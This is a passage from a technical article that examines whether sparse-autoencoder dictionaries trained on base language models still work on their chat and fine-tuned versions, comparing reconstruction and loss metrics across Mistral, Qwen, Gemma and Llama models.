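The two dictionaries differ more clearly in reconstruction. The base-trained dictionary's squared error is 26% higher than the chat-trained one's, even though it uses 25% more latents. The gap would probably be wider at equal sparsity.

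In the reverse direction, Mistral's chat-trained dictionary does considerably worse on the base model. Delta loss more than doubles, from 0.12 to 0.28, and explained variance drops by 15.5 percentage points. L0 falls from 95 to 72, so some of the decline may come from latents that no longer reach their threshold. Qwen's chat-trained dictionary, by contrast, works nearly as well on the base model as the base-trained one, with a delta loss of 0.38 against 0.36, but it uses twice as many latents.

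The strangest result is for Qwen's chat model, where the base-trained dictionary has a much lower delta loss than the chat-trained one (0.24 against 0.43), even though it explains 17 percentage points less variance and uses a third fewer latents. The lower delta loss doesn't establish that it represents the chat model better, because instruction tuning had made Qwen worse at predicting The Pile, raising its loss from 2.29 to 2.99. A dictionary that fails to reproduce some of what tuning added may move the model's predictions back towards the base model's, which are better on this text. The researchers didn't report KL divergence from the unmodified chat model, which would have shown whether this happened.

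### Outlier-norm tokens

To find the tokens with unusually long vectors, the researchers rescaled the activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for Mistral, and set a length threshold for each pair of models. The Mistral threshold was 200, about three times the average. In each of the six models, between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens exceeded the threshold.

Most of the outliers were special tokens, but instruction tuning changed which tokens were outliers. In Qwen's base model, every outlier was a beginning-of-sequence token, at a rate of about one in 2,048. The chat model had these at the same rate, plus two to three other outliers per 2,048 tokens, always within the first ten positions. In Mistral's base model, 63% of the outliers were beginning-of-sequence tokens, 26% were first newlines and 11% were paragraph symbols. In the chat model, 53% were beginning-of-sequence tokens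 and 46% were newlines, so masking only the special tokens would have left nearly half of the outliers in the evaluation.

The next table gives the scores on the two chat models with these tokens included. The "fine-tuned" rows are for base-trained dictionaries after brief extra training on the chat model.

| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Squared error | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
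|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Chat-trained | 101 | 69.4% | 1,054 | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral | Base-trained | 170 | 32.2% | 724,350 | 0.14 | 98.38% |
| Mistral | Base-trained, fine-tuned | 86 | 65.4% | 1,189 | 0.11 | 98.75% |
| Qwen | Chat-trained | 28 | 76.2% | 198 | 0.43 | 95.73% |
| Qwen | Base-trained | 46 | −160.2% | 67,934 | 0.70 | 93.08% |
| Qwen | Base-trained, fine-tuned | 28 | 74.2% | 215 | 0.39 | 96.06% |

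For the base-trained Mistral dictionary, squared error rises from 1,327 to 724,350, a factor of about 550. If 0.22% of tokens cause the whole increase, their average error is roughly 330 million. The base-trained dictionary hasn't been fitted to the chat model's version of these vectors. They are not inherently hard to reconstruct, since the chat-trained dictionary's error doesn't change at all.

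Average L0 rises from 126 to 170. Outliers making up 0.22% of tokens cause this increase of 44, so about 20,000 latents fire on each outlier. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 16,600, half of the dictionary. These dictionaries use ReLU, which doesn't limit how many latents a very long vector can activate.

The base-trained dictionary's explained variance of 32.2% seems inconsistent with the usual formula, which divides the total error by the total variance. Under that formula, the variance would be $724{,}350 / 0.678$, or about 1.07 million. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations, so the chat-trained dictionary's error of 1,054 would then give an explained variance of 99.9%, but the table has 69.4%. The figures make more sense if the evaluation code computed a ratio for each token and averaged the ratios. In that case, the base-trained dictionary's error on an outlier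 token is about 130 times the token's squared distance from the mean. Its reconstructions of these tokens are therefore far worse than guessing the mean, and averaging over tokens hides much of this error.

Loss recovered barely reflects the reconstruction error on the outliers. In Mistral, including them lowers it only from 98.85% to 98.38%. The damage to Mistral's predictions is also limited, with delta loss rising from 0.10 to 0.14. One possible reason is that each later block rescales its input to a standard length, so a vector that is much too long does little harm if it points in roughly the right direction. In Qwen, including the outliers nearly triples delta loss, from 0.24 to 0.70, and the base-trained dictionary, which had looked better than the chat-trained one, now looks clearly worse.

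All of these dictionaries used an L1 penalty, and TopK dictionaries might have a different problem with outliers. Delisle and Tan found that TopK dictionaries often reconstruct the dominant direction from several latents that each point partly elsewhere, with the unwanted parts cancelling out. The latents involved vary between training runs. If a fine-tuned model's long vectors activated these latents in slightly different proportions, the unwanted parts might no longer cancel. Nobody seems to have tested this on a base and chat pair.

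### Repairing the dictionary

The fine-tuned dictionaries avoid the outlier problem without excluding any tokens. For Mistral, the researchers continued training the base dictionary on 5 million activation vectors from the chat model, again on text from The Pile. This was 0.6% of the original 800 million. Because the batch size was 256 instead of 4,096, the extra training still took about a tenth as many steps as the original run.

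The resulting dictionary scores close to a chat-trained one, with a delta loss of 0.11 compared with 0.08 for the chat-trained dictionary, and explained variance of 65.4% compared with 69.4%. It uses 15% fewer latents, which probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens were enough to get a slightly lower delta loss than the chat-trained dictionary at the same L0. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings and thought the procedure could be improved.

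They didn't check whether the latents of the fine-tuned dictionaries were as easy to interpret as those of a dictionary trained from scratch. They also used The Pile for both the extra training and the evaluation, so the scores show that the dictionaries adapted to the new weights, but not that they learned anything about conversations.

Google has since adopted a version of this approach. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) start the chat-model dictionaries as copies of the base-model ones and then train them on conversations. The prompts come from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma 3 chat models generated the responses. McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base dictionary speeds up convergence and makes sparsity easier to control. It also lets researchers compare the two dictionaries directly. Google DeepMind (2025)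 announced the release in December 2025. It includes a chat version of every dictionary, for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### The failure on Gemma 2B

The first-generation Gemma 2B was a complete failure, even with outlier tokens left out.

| Dictionary trained on | Scored on | L0 | Explained variance | Squared error | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
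| Gemma chat | Gemma chat | 60 | 79.1% | 302 | 0.06 | 99.40% |
| Gemma base | Gemma chat | 219 | −1,499% | 40,534 | 6.99 | 25.32% |
| Gemma base | Gemma base | 39 | 77.6% | 80 | 0.45 | 95.63% |
| Gemma chat | Gemma base | 6,928 | −266,213% | 855,916 | 96.19 | −832% |

Splicing the base-trained dictionary into the chat model raises the loss from 3.13 to 10.12 nats, most of the way to the 12.45 of a uniform guess. Splicing the chat-trained dictionary into the base model is far worse than zero ablation, and more than a fifth of the dictionary's latents fire on the average token, so the decomposition is no longer usefully sparse.

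The researchers traced this failure to the weights, which differ much more between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2B than between the base and fine-tuned versions of the other models they examined. Another comparison also found that nearly every metric got much worse for Gemma 2B but stayed in a reasonable range for Mistral-7B. This kind of failure is easy to spot because it affects every score in the table.

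### Prompts and responses

The Pile differs from what people type into chat models, so the researchers took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and had each chat model respond by always choosing its most probable next token. They scored the prompts and the responses (or rollouts) separately, replacing activations only in the part they were scoring. They used only the dictionaries trained on The Pile and again left out outliers.

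| Chat model and text | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Loss before splicing | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, responses | Chat-trained | 168 | 54.4% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, responses | Base-trained | 190 | 49.7% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Mistral, prompts | Chat-trained | 95 | 62.6% | 3.25 | −0.08 |
| Mistral, prompts | Base-trained | 147 | 52.3% | 3.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, responses | Chat-trained | 43 | 66.6% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
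| Qwen, responses | Base-trained | 30 | 57.0% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, prompts | Chat-trained | 31 | 67.1% | 4.20 | 2.35 |
| Qwen, prompts | Base-trained | 58 | 55.3% | 4.20 | −0.51 |

On Mistral's responses, the two dictionaries perform similarly, but both do worse than on The Pile. The chat-trained dictionary explains 14.8 percentage points less variance than it did there, and the base-trained dictionary explains 4.7 points less than the chat-trained one. The change of text therefore reduced explained variance about three times as much as the change of model. For Qwen, the two reductions are about equal, at 9.5 and 9.6 points.

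Loss recovered on Mistral's responses is still above 97% for both dictionaries, but the model's next-token probabilities fall considerably. A loss of 0.16 means the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 85%. This falls to 63% with the chat-trained dictionary and 61% with the base-trained one.

Gemma 2B's base-trained dictionary fails on this text as well. It adds 19.13 nats on the responses and 39.97 on the prompts.

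### How splicing can lower the loss on prompts

Several of the delta losses on prompts are zero or negative, meaning that substituting the dictionary's reconstructions did not hurt the model's predictions and sometimes improved them. Lieberum and colleagues found the same for some Gemma Scope dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B's chat model. They attribute this to post-training, which teaches a model to write good responses but does not reward it for predicting what the user will type. The model's predictions on the prompt may therefore be poor, in which case changing them can just as easily improve them.

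The definition of delta loss makes this more precise. Let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token in the text, $p$ the chat model's prediction and $q$ the prediction after splicing. The expected delta loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_r[-\ln q] - \mathbb{E}_r[-\ln p] = \text{KL}(r\,\|\,q) - \text{KL}(r\,\|\,p),$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is closer to $r$ than $p$ is. For example, suppose users continue a prompt with one of two words equally often, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If splicing changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls by 0.29 nats. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.04 nats, so the dictionary has changed the model's behaviour slightly and happened to correct some of its overconfidence.

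On text the model itself sampled, $r = p$ and only the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ is left, so this can't happen on average. For Qwen, the base-trained dictionary appears to beat the chat-trained one by 2.86 nats on prompts, but it is worse by 0.11 nats on the model's own responses.

Each token in the Alpaca responses is the most probable one, so the responses aren't quite sampled text, but they are much closer to it than The Pile is. This makes it more likely that the base-trained Qwen dictionary's advantage on The Pile was also an artefact of text that the chat model predicts badly.

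### Gemma 2

In a larger test with Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for the chat model at three layers, using the same kind of pretraining documents as for the base model. They put the marker that opens a user's turn before each document and the marker that opens the model's turn after it. They excluded the first marker's tokens from training because their vectors have very large norms and are identical in every document.

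They then had the chat model write 1,024 responses to prompts from the instruction-tuning data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, sampling at temperature 1. At this temperature the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, so delta loss on the responses estimates KL divergence. The base-trained dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat-trained ones did. This is better evidence than the corresponding result on The Pile.

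The gap was larger in FVU than in delta loss, as it was for Mistral. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already has and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) start from the success of transfer to study what fine-tuning changes.

A difference in average length between the base and chat models' vectors doesn't explain the gap. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the chat model's vectors to match the base model's average length. This lowered L0 for individual dictionaries but made the trade-off between error and sparsity very slightly worse.

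Dictionaries trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model reconstructed its chat model's activations on user prompts well, though no chat-trained dictionaries were available for comparison. The failure seen with the first-generation Gemma 2B evidently doesn't extend to its successor.

A near-tie between base-trained and chat-trained dictionaries is limited evidence here, because the chat-trained ones did not learn from the chat model's own conversations. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on the chat model's activations, but the text was web documents placed between chat markers. The Mistral and Qwen dictionaries trained on The Pile have the same limitation. If a concept occurs mainly in conversations, both the base-trained and chat-trained dictionaries may lack a latent for it and still score about the same. This happened with the refusal direction in Qwen, where the training text mattered more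 than the choice between base and chat model. A dictionary trained on the chat model's own conversations, like those in Gemma Scope 2, would be a more demanding reference.

### Similar delta losses from one dictionary

When no chat-trained dictionary is available for comparison, some researchers splice a base-trained dictionary into both models and check whether it degrades them by similar amounts. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) did this in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* before using a Gemma Scope dictionary to suppress knowledge about biological weapons. On 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, splicing added 0.8631 nats to the loss of Gemma 2 2B and 0.8860 to that of its chat version, a difference of less than 3%. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the dictionary can transfer to the chat model.

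The dictionary does about as well on the chat model as on the base model, but the loss increase of 0.86 nats is large and multiplies perplexity by about 2.4 in both. A dictionary that was useless on both models would have done equally well in this comparison, so the result is some evidence about the effect of changing the model but very little about whether the dictionary is good enough.

In their main experiment, Farrell and colleagues set each of ten biology-related latents to a large negative value whenever it fired, and the chat model then answered fewer questions about hazardous biology correctly. When they kept the same triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents, the effect was much weaker and the damage to other text was greater. So the base-trained directions had specific effects in the chat model. Oddly, swapping in random directions made no difference in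 the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, for which they had trained their own dictionary.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, tested far more dictionaries. They took 64 residual-stream dictionaries trained on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, two for each layer, and applied them to the chat version on 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They found no significant increase in delta loss or L0 except at the last layer. For one middle-layer dictionary, delta loss was lower on the chat model (0.090) than on the base model (0.162).

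He and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the dictionaries suit the chat model better. They think the chat task is more robust to errors in the activations. The comparison also appears to use different text for each model, and ordinary conversation may be easier to predict than web documents. If the average includes what users typed, the effect described above could lower it further. Most importantly, He and colleagues report only L0 and delta loss for the chat model, not reconstruction error, which had the larger gap in both Mistral and Gemma 2 9B.

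*DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar late-layer exception in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. When it compared base-trained and chat-trained dictionaries with identical settings inside the chat model, they behaved similarly except at the deepest layer tested, where their delta losses differed. The experiments on Mistral, Qwen and the first Gemma covered only a middle layer, so they couldn't have detected a late-layer difference.

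### Longer conversations

Chat transcripts can also be much longer than a dictionary's training passages. He et al. trained dictionaries on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. The test used the base model, so only the text was different. Over the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The increase had levelled off by the end of the documents.

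This loss is small compared with some of those above, which suggests that length alone is not a serious obstacle up to 8,192 tokens. Part of the 12% may be due to the long documents coming from a different collection rather than to their length. Modern chat models accept far longer inputs, which the test did not cover.

### What "transfers" means under each score

Whether a dictionary counts as transferring depends on the score, the text and the reference used. The table below shows the base-trained dictionary's result divided by the chat-trained dictionary's result for each chat model in the 2024 experiment. A value of 1 means the two are equal. The results exclude outlier tokens.

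| Chat model and text | Squared error | L0 | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, The Pile | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Mistral, responses | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| Qwen, The Pile | 1.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, responses | 1.29 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2B, The Pile | 134 | 3.7 | over 100 |
| Gemma 2B, responses | 247 | 4.7 | 48 |

Transfer measured by loss recovered means little more than that the chat model still works much better with the base-trained dictionary than a model with no information about the text. Only Gemma 2B fails that test. If transfer is measured by delta loss on the chat model's own responses, the base-trained dictionary should change the model's predictions about as much as a chat-trained dictionary would. Mistral and Qwen come within 10% to 20% of this, which is good enough for many purposes.

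Squared error measures whether the dictionary captures as much of the chat model's internal state as of the base model's. It roughly does for Mistral and does less well for Qwen, in both cases only when the outlier tokens are excluded. This score is more useful than delta loss for finding out what instruction tuning added, because a new feature can account for variance without much effect on the next token. L0 is harder to interpret directly. Qwen's L0 ratio of 0.67 on The Pile comes with 74% more error, so it doesn't indicate efficiency.

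## Why dictionaries carry over to fine-tuned models, and when they do not

A dictionary trained on a base model could work on the chat version for several reasons. Instruction tuning might barely change the activation vectors, so the dictionary's inputs remain close to its training data. Tuning might instead change the vectors a lot but still build them from the same directions, with old latents firing in new contexts. Tuning might also add directions the dictionary doesn't have, but if these carry little variance and hardly affect the next token, missing them barely changes the usual scores.

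A dictionary trained on the base model is a good tool for finding out what fine-tuning did if the tuning reuses directions the base model already has. But it misses any new directions that tuning adds, which are the changes the researcher is looking for.

These claims all concern the difference between the two models' vectors at the same token, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}$, but they lead to different predictions.

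| What tuning mostly does | Size of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ | Latents active at the same token | Error compared with a chat-trained dictionary | Delta loss compared with a chat-trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves activations alone | Small | Mostly the same | About equal | About equal |
| Reuses old directions | Can be large | Different | About equal | About equal |
| Adds minor new directions | Small to moderate | Mostly the same | Higher | About equal |

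A model can do some of each, for example by changing little on most tokens and a lot on a few.

### Changing the text and the model separately

The Mistral, Qwen and Gemma scores in the previous section come from *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). Galichin and colleagues interpret that paper as attributing transfer to the similarity of the activations. They argue instead that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing directions, which they call feature drift.

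Galichin and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$ on six base models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated web collection. They then changed the text and the model one at a time, using LMSYS-Chat-1M as the chat text.

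| Model | Text | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Base | SlimPajama | Starting point |
| Base | Chat | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Chat | A further 2–3% higher |
| Chat | SlimPajama | Not reported |

Changing the text reduced the dictionaries' performance more than changing the model did, as with Mistral in the previous section. Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models with chat text, and the dictionaries trained on the base models performed about 9% worse than these.

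The text doesn't specify whether these percentages are percentage points of FVU or relative changes, and the difference is large. If FVU starts at 0.20, a rise of 7.5 percentage points brings it to 0.275, which is 38% more error, while a relative rise of 7.5% brings it to 0.215.

The last row of the table also matters. The 2–3% is the effect of changing the model on chat text:

$$S(M_{\text{chat}}, D_{\text{chat}}) - S(M_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{chat}}).$$

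It equals the effect on web text, $S(M_{\text{chat}}, D_{\text{web}}) - S(M_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{web}})$, only if the effects of model and text simply add up. When Kissane and colleagues changed only the model, on The Pile, the variance that the base-trained Mistral dictionary left unexplained rose from 31.9% to 39.1%, even though one might expect tuning to change activations most on conversations, where it trains the model to behave differently. The dictionaries and models were different, so the results are hard to compare directly, but this is a reason not to treat 2–3% as the general effect of changing the model. Galichin and colleagues had already run 10 million tokens of SlimPajama through both versions of each model for another test, so computing the missing score would have taken little extra work.

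The 9% gap between the base-trained and chat-trained dictionaries is probably an underestimate. The chat-trained dictionaries were trained on 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base-trained ones, and more training would presumably have lowered their error.

Qwen2.5 was an exception, with minimal degradation under every condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pretraining data. That is plausible, but massive activations could produce the same result. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction carries nearly all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, even when the first position is excluded. Galichin and colleagues excluded only the beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens, so if the same direction dominates in the layers they used, FVU would hardly change whatever tuning did to the rest of the vector. Computing FVU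 without that direction would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Tokens on which the models differ

To test whether similar activations could explain transfer, Galichin and colleagues measured the share of tokens whose base and chat vectors have a cosine below 0.9. On SlimPajama, the median share across models was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle ones and 12.7% in the late ones. The vectors therefore stay close on most tokens, but transfer on the remaining tokens, roughly one in seven, needs another explanation.

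Galichin and colleagues say that the dictionaries still reconstruct these divergent vectors well, and cite the FVU scores above. But those scores are averages over all tokens, so they can hide a larger increase in error on the divergent ones. Suppose 15% of tokens diverge, they account for 15% of the error, and all the added error from changing the model falls on them. If total error rises by 2.5%, the error on divergent tokens would rise by 17%. If FVU instead rises by 2.5 percentage points from 0.20, their error would rise by 83%. The claim is therefore convincing only if the reported percentages are relative increases rather than percentage points.

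A more direct test is the explained ratio, which they compute only on the divergent tokens:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}, \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}})}.$$

The ratio divides the dictionary's error on the chat vector by the error from using the base model's vector in its place, which is the average squared length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. It was between 0.3 and 0.7 across models and depths.

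If the dictionary could represent none of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, all of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ would end up in the reconstruction error, and the ratio would be at least 1. A ratio below 1 therefore shows that the dictionary captures part of what tuning changed, but not necessarily all of it. With a ratio of 0.5, the dictionary could entirely miss a component with up to half the squared length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

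The filter also makes a low ratio easy to get. When the base and chat vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the chat vector's squared length, however long the base vector is. Any dictionary that loses less than 19% of the squared length on these tokens therefore scores below 1. So the explained ratio mostly shows that the dictionary does a passable job on the divergent tokens, which the averages above couldn't establish.

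### Which latents fire

The feature-drift hypothesis also predicts that different latents fire in the two models. Galichin and colleagues measure this with the intersection ratio, again on the divergent tokens:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

where $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents active in each model at the same token. It was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents on each side, this means the two models have between 18 and 67 latents in common. Two random sets of 100 out of 65,536 would share 0.15 on average.

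Galichin and colleagues note that a low ratio could mean either that the dictionary represents the chat vectors badly or that tuning has reassigned the latents. They rule out bad representation based on the FVU scores. But a low ratio could also arise because a dictionary with many times more latents than dimensions can often rebuild nearly the same vector from a different set of latents. TopK adds to this effect, because a tiny change can replace the latent ranked 100th with the one ranked 101st. Some latents would then be replaced without any change in what the model represents.

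There is no baseline for how much the sets differ when nothing important has changed. One could recompute the ratio after adding random noise of the same length as $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the base vectors, or compare the base model with itself on two contexts that move the vector by the same amount. Even the intersection ratio on the tokens with a cosine above 0.9 would help. If it were also around 0.5 there, the low values on other tokens would be much less striking.

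*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on how unstable latents are. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model, separately on four tasks and encoded held-out examples with frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the original model. These dictionaries use JumpReLU, not TopK. The next table gives the average cosine similarity between activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, and between the corresponding lists of latent values, for dictionaries with 262,144 latents.

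| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

After training on only 2,000 examples per task (50 for tool calling), the latents change far more than the activations do. Considerable turnover in latents is therefore unsurprising on tokens with a cosine below 0.9, and an intersection ratio of 0.1 to 0.5 is weaker evidence of reassignment than it seems.

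Chopra's numbers also show how a high cosine can be misleading. Suppose a share $s$ of every vector's squared length comes from a fixed offset that is the same for all tokens and both models, and that the rest is at right angles to it. If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine of $c$, the cosine of what remains after removing the offset is

$$c' = \frac{c - s}{1 - s}.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.96$, $c'$ is only 0.6. A dictionary can put the offset into its decoder bias, so its latents mostly have to represent the remainder, where the change is large. A massive activation that fine-tuning leaves alone would have the same effect as the offset. Chopra did not report the size of the offset or the reconstruction error, so it isn't clear how much of the divergence comes from geometry and how much from the latents' thresholds. Even so, any claim that the activations barely change should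 be checked after subtracting the mean.

Galichin and colleagues' own case study suggests that directions learned from the base model don't account for everything in the chat model. They computed the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and tried to rebuild it from the base-trained dictionary's latents. A reconstruction from the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, leaving 74% of its squared length unexplained. Using 64 latents selected the same way in the base model gave only 0.34, and the two sets shared just five latents.

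This fits the idea that tuning makes different old latents respond to harmful requests, but most of the direction is still missing. The restriction to 64 latents with non-negative weights and the choice of training text may each be partly responsible. The dictionary was trained on web pages, and the earlier refusal experiment found that a dictionary trained on The Pile also represented this direction poorly, even when it was trained on the chat model's activations. A base-trained dictionary may therefore lack a direction that tuning did not create.

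### Crosscoders and chat-only latents

Researchers can look for new directions by training a dictionary on both models at once. In 2024, Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders, which do this by giving each latent a single value $f_i$ at each token and a separate decoder direction for each model. In the original form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right).$$

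If both directions have a similar length, the latent belongs to both models. If the base direction has a length near zero, it is a candidate for something that tuning introduced. (The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 join several layers of one model instead, so they can't make this comparison.)

Crosscoders do find such latents. Galichin and colleagues cite 2025 work from Anthropic where the latents corresponded to tool use and apologies in an instruction-tuned model. They also cite a study that trained a dictionary directly on $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and found latents behind refusal. Taken at face value, these results are evidence that tuning adds directions.

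But the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look new. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and that the latent's value is fixed at 1 whenever the concept is present. The best length $v$ for the base direction minimises $(0.2 - v)^2 + \lambda v$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best length is 0 for the base direction and 0.75 for the chat direction. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the strength. The L1 shrinkage described in the first section makes values too small, and here it also leads to a wrong conclusion about which model has the concept.

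The penalty has another flaw. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has two directions, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together. The penalty is the same either way:

$$f\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right) = f\,\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|_2 + f\,\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|_2.$$

The loss is no lower with the single latent than with the pair. Both problems can make a count of chat-only latents from a crosscoder with an L1 penalty much too high. A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids them in these examples, because it doesn't penalise direction lengths and the pair would use up two of its active places instead of one. To check a particular latent, one can fit the base model's activations to the latent's chat direction and see whether the coefficient is close to zero.

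Even a genuine chat-only latent may represent a direction that the base model already has, because a crosscoder compares the two models at the same token. For example, a base model presumably has a direction for apologies, which is active when it reads one. If tuning makes the chat model activate that direction already at the end of a harmful request, the direction is active only in the chat model at that token. The crosscoder then needs a latent with a chat direction and no base direction. This is the kind of change the feature-drift hypothesis describes. To show that the direction is new, researchers would also have to check that the base model doesn't use it elsewhere, for instance by comparing it with the directions in a base-trained dictionary.

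### The last layers

Galichin and colleagues' deepest dictionaries were at about 75% of each model's depth, which is layer 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. The late-layer exception that *DLM-Scope* found in Dream-7B was deeper, at layer 27. Of the six layers where it tested TopK dictionaries (1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27), this was the only one where the base-trained dictionary raised the loss much more than the chat-trained one when the tuned model was writing 30-token responses.

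The paper interprets the gap to mean that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs for following instructions. An error at layer 27 also passes through almost no later computation before it reaches the output. This could turn a small difference in reconstruction into a large difference in delta loss, but it can't explain the gap on its own because it applies to the chat-trained dictionary too. The paper measures explained variance against $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2$ without subtracting the mean, which makes small differences in reconstruction harder to see.

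The matching delta losses in the early layers don't imply that both dictionaries preserve the model's computation equally well, because inserting a sparse dictionary into Dream's early layers can lower the model's loss.

Other studies also found the largest changes in late layers. Chopra's latents diverged most at layer 22 of 26, and He and colleagues' Llama dictionaries had a significant increase in delta loss and L0 only at the last layer. Tuning changes which tokens a model writes, and activations in the last layers most directly determine the next token, so it makes sense that the vectors change most there. Good transfer in the middle of a model therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer near the end.

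### Code and mathematics

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project, tested a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code and MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. It used public dictionaries for the base models, at layer 6 of Gemma and layer 8 of Mistral, and scored the dictionaries on their own training datasets, using a sample of 256,000 tokens. The explained variance and losses exclude tokens with outlier norms.

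| Model | Cosine with base | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 1 | 83 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.76% |
| MetaMath | 0.965 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.64% |
| Gemma 2B base | 1 | 54 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2B Python | 0.669 | 85 | −10.27 | 4.21 | 0.1% |

For MetaMath, delta loss barely changes. The students write that explained variance rises a little, but their table shows it falling from 0.68 to 0.58, a 31% increase in unexplained variance.

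Worse reconstruction with nearly unchanged predictions is what one would expect if fine-tuning added minor new directions. A rough calculation supports this. If the base and fine-tuned vectors have equal length, a cosine of 0.965 means that $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has about 7% of their squared length. That amount is a larger percentage of the variance, which is smaller than the squared length because it excludes the mean. Unexplained variance rose by 10 percentage points, a similar amount, so the dictionary may have missed most of what fine-tuning changed. However, the evaluation text wasn't mathematical, so the small delta loss is weak evidence of how well the dictionary would work on the problems MetaMath was made for.

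Dictionaries trained on the base Gemma 2B clearly failed to transfer to the Python version, but probably not because of the code training. The Python version started from the instruction-tuned model, on which these dictionaries already fail completely. One commenter, a former Google employee, offered an informed guess that the base model and the Python version were distilled separately, meaning that each was trained to imitate a larger model, and that the two larger models were similar but not identical. In that case, the Python version would not be a fine-tune of the base model in the usual sense. The students replied that the Python version was fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned model, probably with few updates, so they expected the commenter's explanation to apply to the base and instruction-tuned models as well.

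Whatever the cause, the pair can't isolate the effect of code training. That would require a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned model and scored on both that model and the Python version. The pair does show that comparing activations first can catch a gross failure with little compute. Again assuming equal lengths, a cosine of 0.669 means the squared length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is about two thirds that of the vectors themselves, and there was little reason to expect a dictionary to carry over after such a large change.

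### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

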